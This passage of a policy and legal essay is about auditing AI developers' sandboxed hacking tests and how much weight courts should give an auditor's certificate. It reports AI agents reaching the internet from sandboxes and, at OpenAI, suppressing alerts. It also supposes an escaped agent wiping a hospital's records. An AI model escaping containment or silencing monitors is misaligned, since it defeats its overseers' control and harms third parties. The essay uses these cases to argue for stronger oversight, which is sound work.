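A licensed auditor checking whether a developer isolates its hacking tests and monitors them live would need a security engineer who can trace every route out of the sandbox, including through internal services like the one OpenAI's agents used. The engineer must examine the network itself on the day of a test and be free to attack it. The same access must extend to outside partners, because an auditor who only interviewed Anthropic and Irregular would have heard the same wrong answer from both.

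She would also need the complete records. In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs had reached the internet. If an auditor had read 1,000 of those runs chosen at random, the chance that her sample included any of the six would have been only

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 4%

She would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. No team of people can do that in a few weeks, so she needs software to search all the records, money to run it, and somebody who knows how often it misses things. She could measure that by planting records of staged escapes among the real records and counting how many the software finds.

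The auditor should also test how the developer's staff respond to alerts. She should be able to set off a realistic alert at three in the morning, without warning the people on duty, and time how long they take to stop the run. She should read the alerts that staff dismissed over the past year and ask why they dismissed them. If the developer chooses which dates she reviews, she may miss an important alert.

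To judge whether the arrangements would contain a stronger model, an auditor needs an evaluator who can work with the developer's newest unreleased system while its safeguards are off. Few developers will want to allow this access, and their worry is reasonable, since a careless auditor could cause the accident she came to prevent. She would have to run the tests on the developer's premises or under security at least as strict, and for longer than the four days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

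If no public body has set a limit on the risk, the auditor should publish her risk estimate and its assumptions, but refuse to certify the tests as safe. Certifying them would make her own tolerance for other people's losses the standard.

Finally, the auditor needs records that neither the developer's staff nor its agents could have changed. Agents at OpenAI were able to suppress alerts, so a developer would have to copy its logs during each test to a system the agents can't reach, and let the auditor compare that copy with the originals.

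## What weight one body's approval carries with another

The law determines how much weight a court must give an auditor's certificate in a lawsuit. Depending on the rule, the certificate could be one piece of evidence among many or could end the case before trial.

Suppose a licensed auditor examines a developer's hacking tests in 2028 and certifies that the sandbox has no route to the internet and that staff stop a run within ten minutes of a severe alert. Two months later, an engineer changes a network setting, which lets an agent escape and wipe a hospital's records. Staff take 40 minutes to act on the alert. The hospital sues for negligence, and the developer offers the certificate in its defense.

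### Evidence the jury may weigh

American courts usually give private standards only this weak effect. Marchant (2025), in *Swords and Shields*, reviewed decades of cases to work out how courts should treat standards for self-driving cars. Like Hurwitz and Lu, he found that meeting or breaking a private standard is usually evidence of whether someone took reasonable care, but isn't conclusive. In *Jorgensen v. Horton* (1973), for example, the Iowa Supreme Court held that breaking a private safety code was not negligence in itself.

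Courts give more weight to a standard from a recognised standards organisation than to one from a few companies, and more still if the whole industry accepts it. This would count against the companies' planned Standards Authority at first. But including outsiders can also weaken a standard's standing in court. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin appeals court let a trial judge exclude a ladder standard as evidence of industry custom because people from outside the industry had sat on the committee. Marchant rightly objects that courts should encourage standards bodies to include such people.

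Compliance often helps a company more against punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, because it suggests that the company did not knowingly ignore a danger. Compliance may not help if the company knew about a remaining risk and did nothing. If the developer's staff had dismissed similar alerts before, the hospital would use records of those dismissals to seek punitive damages despite the certificate.

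Marchant wants courts to give private standards substantial weight, since lay jurors need a benchmark and companies need a reason to adopt the standards. When he wrote, no maker of self-driving cars had publicly committed to any of the main safety standards. He chairs a group drafting a standard on how organisations should govern AI, so he isn't neutral, but he also lists difficulties, including that jurors may not be able to tell whether a company followed a complex standard.

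In the hospital's case, the jury would hear from the auditor and from the hospital's expert, who would point out that the network had changed since the audit. The certificate, though good evidence about the day of the inspection, is much weaker evidence about the night of the escape.

### Breaking a safety statute

A statute can have a stronger effect. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit a buggy that was travelling at night without the lights New York law required. The trial judge told the jury that it could treat the missing lights as some evidence of the buggy driver's negligence. Benjamin Cardozo, then on New York's highest court, held that breaking the statute without an excuse was more than some evidence of negligence and "is negligence in itself", which lawyers call negligence per se.

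In California, the rule applies only if the breach caused the injury, the injury is of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belongs to the group the statute protects. Even then, the court only presumes negligence, and the defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

If a statute required developers to stop a run within ten minutes of a severe alert, the hospital would mainly have to prove that staff took 40 minutes and that the delay caused the damage. The legislature would already have set the acceptable response time. The certificate would count for little, because it describes how staff usually respond and not what they did that night.

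It is less clear whether a breach of California's SB 53 would help the hospital. The hospital could argue that the developer broke the law by ignoring a ten-minute limit in its own framework. The developer would reply that the act targets catastrophes, not one hospital's lost records. It could add that the legislature let companies write their own frameworks, and so did not mean to make each promise in them a legal standard of care.

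Obeying a statute usually doesn't give a company a complete defence, because courts treat most safety laws as minimums. *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993) is an exception. Reye's syndrome left a baby severely disabled after his mother gave him aspirin. The package carried a warning in English, as federal rules required, but she could read only Spanish. The California Supreme Court accepted that a careful company must sometimes do more than a statute demands. But it adopted the English-only rule as the standard of care in this case, because it thought legislatures and agencies were better placed to decide which languages a label needs. A developer could make the same argument about a ten-minute limit if a public body had studied alerts and chosen that figure deliberately.

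### A presumption the other side must overcome

A court applying a rebuttable presumption accepts a conclusion, such as that the developer took reasonable care, unless the other side produces enough evidence against it. Under a 2003 Texas law, a manufacturer is presumed not liable for a product's design if the product met the federal safety standards that governed the risk. The injured person can overcome this presumption by proving that the standards did not adequately protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information when the government was setting them.

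The Texas Supreme Court applied the presumption in *American Honda v. Milburn* (2024). Sarah Milburn was paralysed in a crash while riding in the back of a Honda minivan, and argued that its seat belt was so confusing that passengers would wear it wrongly. A jury agreed and held Honda responsible for about $26 million. The court overturned the verdict because the belt met the federal standard and Milburn had not produced enough evidence that the standard was inadequate.

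If certified hacking tests created a similar presumption, the dispute would be less about whether the developer took enough care and more about whether the auditor's criteria were good enough. The hospital would need an expert who could explain why those criteria were too weak, and developers would own most of the data on escapes and alerts. The hospital would have a better chance if it found that the developer had hidden from the auditor alerts it had dismissed earlier. But the Texas law covers mandatory federal standards, so it is not a precedent for giving a private auditor's opinion this much legal weight.

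### Ohio's safe harbour for cybersecurity

Ohio went further in 2018 to encourage companies to protect personal data. A company has a defence to a claim that poor security led to a data breach if it has written, maintained and followed a cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 standards. The programme must also suit the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.

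The law doesn't require a certificate. The company has to prove in court that it conformed, so both sides may still need experts. If the company succeeds, it defeats the claim even if jurors think a careful company would have done more. The defence covers tort claims but not claims for breach of contract.

Under a similar law for hacking tests, the developer would use its certificate to show that it had a suitable programme. The hospital would answer that staff who took 40 minutes were not following the programme. A judge or jury would then have to decide whether one bad night was enough for the developer to lose the law's protection, because the phrase "reasonably conforms" does not settle that question.

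Ohio's law wouldn't have protected OpenAI in July 2026, because it shields companies that suffer a breach, not those whose agents cause one. Hugging Face could have tried to use the law if people had sued in Ohio over stolen personal data.

When its chosen framework changes, a company normally has a year to comply with the new version. That is reasonable for most office networks but too long for frontier AI, where a developer could keep its legal protection for months after an incident had shown that its sandbox design was unsafe. Connecticut's 2021 law offers a more cautious model. It protects companies with similar programmes only from punitive damages, so people harmed by a breach can still recover their losses.

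### When approval replaces the lawsuit

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law barred Charles Riegel's negligence and design claims over a balloon catheter that had burst during an operation on his heart. The FDA had approved the catheter under its strictest review for medical devices, and the Court reasoned that allowing the claims would let a jury impose its own requirements on the device.

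The Court had reached a different result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), about a pacemaker that had gone through a quicker review, in which the FDA mainly checked that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Court noted that the stricter review took the agency about 1,200 hours on average and the quicker one about 20. The legal difference rested on what each review required, but the hours roughly indicate how much work can justify taking a case away from a jury. When SecureBio evaluated GPT-6 Astra in four business days, even a team of five working full time would have put in only about 160 hours.

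If a certificate displaced lawsuits in this way, a judge would dismiss most of the hospital's claim before trial. The auditor would have made the important decision months earlier, using evidence that came largely from the developer. *Riegel* still allows a claim that a company broke the approved requirements, so the hospital might be able to sue over the 40 minutes if approval required a response within ten minutes, but it could not argue that ten minutes was too slow.

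A legislature that bars lawsuits can provide another way to compensate victims. Since 1988 a federal programme funded by a tax on vaccines has compensated people injured by them without requiring proof of negligence, while the law bars many claims against manufacturers. Developers could pay for a similar fund for victims of escaped agents, but patients whose claims are barred under *Riegel* have no such fund.

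### What Europe's presumption leaves open

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system or general-purpose model that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the European Commission's request) is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The presumption applies once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators can still investigate and show that a system or model breaks the Act. Frontier developers have no such standard for their hacking tests.

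The presumption also doesn't settle a private lawsuit. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of crushed stone that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin. A European standard covered the stone, and products that met it were presumed fit for use. The EU's Court of Justice held that this presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was good enough under the law of sales. A developer could therefore satisfy a regulator by meeting a harmonised standard for sandboxes, and a national court could still decide for itself whether the developer had been careless.

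Europe's new product liability rules favour the injured person. They cover software put on the market after December 9, 2026, and a court must presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm. The rules include no equivalent presumption that a product was safe if it met those requirements. They compensate only individuals, so a hospital suing over its own records would have to rely on national law.

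### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

California considered several of these effects before choosing almost the weakest. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a private certifier's approval would have been a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage if it was valid at the time of the injury, unless the misconduct was intentional.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis described this as "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Like Scholl, the committee expected certifiers to lower their standards to win clients. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, thought only a handful of organisations could qualify as certifiers and counted itself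 among them.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the defence was unnecessary because a developer that followed good standards could already say so in court. They added that victims should not lose their rights because of poor standards. Their argument is largely right, but it overlooks how little a developer can know in advance about how a jury will judge its precautions.

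The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of reasonable care that protected only developers. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations, a plaintiff could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". The presumption may have protected developers much less than it seems to, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to produce evidence of carelessness, and on a natural reading the same evidence would have removed the presumption. The committee also warned that the change could encourage more claims and make cases more complex, and a day in court costs about $10,500 in staff time.

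By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption. The Senate's floor analysis gives no reason for the change, but consumer lawyers and several advocacy groups, whose main complaint had been about liability, still opposed the bill. TechNet now objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". Developers have less reason to buy a voluntary audit if it gives them little protection in court.

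The clause that makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit, but not conclusive, was added later, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among the July 2026 amendments. In the enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, the clause covers "the fact that an audit has been performed", whatever its result, so the hospital could also use it to introduce an audit that found problems. The act also provides that failing to meet a standard under its provisions does not by itself establish liability, so courts cannot treat such a failure as negligence per se.

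California's other audit law, AB 1405, appears to give audits no special effect on a developer's liability. The official digest published by CalMatters mentions sanctions for auditors but no protection for the developers they audit. A California jury in the hospital's case would therefore hear about the certificate and could give it whatever weight it chose.

### Ball's bargain and the federal bills

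*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) argues for a narrower form of protection. Developers could volunteer for oversight by a private body, licensed by the government, which would check that they met a "heightened standard of care". In return, injured people could not sue them in tort over customers' misuse of their models. Several private bodies would compete. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, and his plan resembles Fathom's original bill.

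Ball proposes that a private body oversee the whole company, whereas the amended SB 813 would have certified specific models and applications. He points out that developers update models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version soon describes something customers no longer use. His approach suits hacking tests well, because the private body could examine a company's internal practices and unreleased models.

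But the protection would not cover the hospital's claim, because no customer misused the model. The developer itself had told its agent to practise hacking. The protection also would not have stopped California's suit against OpenAI, because Ball leaves consumer protection laws in place. These limits are sensible. A developer has limited control over what a criminal does with a released model, so there is a fair argument for protecting one that took strong precautions. That argument is weaker for harm from the developer's own sandbox, because it has far more control there.

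The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from many lawsuits over errors made by professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who use AI in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails, and keep that information current. No expert body would have to find the model safe. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. The bill would not apply to the hospital's case, because no professional was using the agent to serve a client.

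The Obernolte and Trahan draft comes closer to the hacking tests because it makes audits compulsory. According to the Assembly committee, the results go to a federal centre that can refer problems to the Attorney General or other agencies. The committee mentions no protection from lawsuits for a developer that passes.

### How much protection should a certificate buy?

The strongest reason to give certificates more weight in court is that auditors can judge a precaution before anyone knows whether it will fail, whereas jurors always know that it did. A judge's warning about hindsight does little to correct their bias. If a certificate protected developers in court, they would also know what to build. Without that protection, a developer could pay for a demanding audit, follow every recommendation and still lose to a sympathetic plaintiff with a persuasive expert.

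The main cost is that a protected developer has less reason to do anything the certificate doesn't require. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer faces a 1% chance each year of an escape that does $500 million of damage, and that a faster alarm would halve the chance for $1 million a year. If the developer expects to pay for any damage, the alarm saves it

0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million

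a year on average, so it buys the alarm. If a certificate ends all lawsuits and the auditor doesn't ask for the alarm, buying it saves the developer nothing. Outsiders then bear an extra $2.5 million a year in expected losses. The auditor could require the alarm, but only if she knows about it and her criteria keep up.

Strong protection also gives developers more reason to seek influence over the auditor. In the same example, the developer's expected liability without the alarm is $5 million a year. A careless developer might pay nearly that much for a certificate that removed this liability, and would have good reason to lobby whoever writes the criteria. If the certificate were only evidence, a lenient auditor would be worth less to the developer, and the hospital's lawyers could expose her leniency in court.

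For now, the evidence supports keeping legal protection weak. The auditors are few and unproven, they depend on developers for access, and California hasn't yet published its criteria for designating them. A legislature that wants to encourage audits could start as Connecticut did, by limiting punitive damages. Stronger protection could come once a public body has set the limit on risk and auditors have shown that they can find staged failures. Protection should end if the developer misled the auditor or significantly changed its sandbox without a new inspection.

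Even then, a certificate should protect only the decisions that the public body and the auditor made. If they had studied how fast agents act and set a ten-minute limit, a jury should not be free to decide after the escape that the limit should have been five. But the hospital should still be able to prove that staff took 40 minutes.
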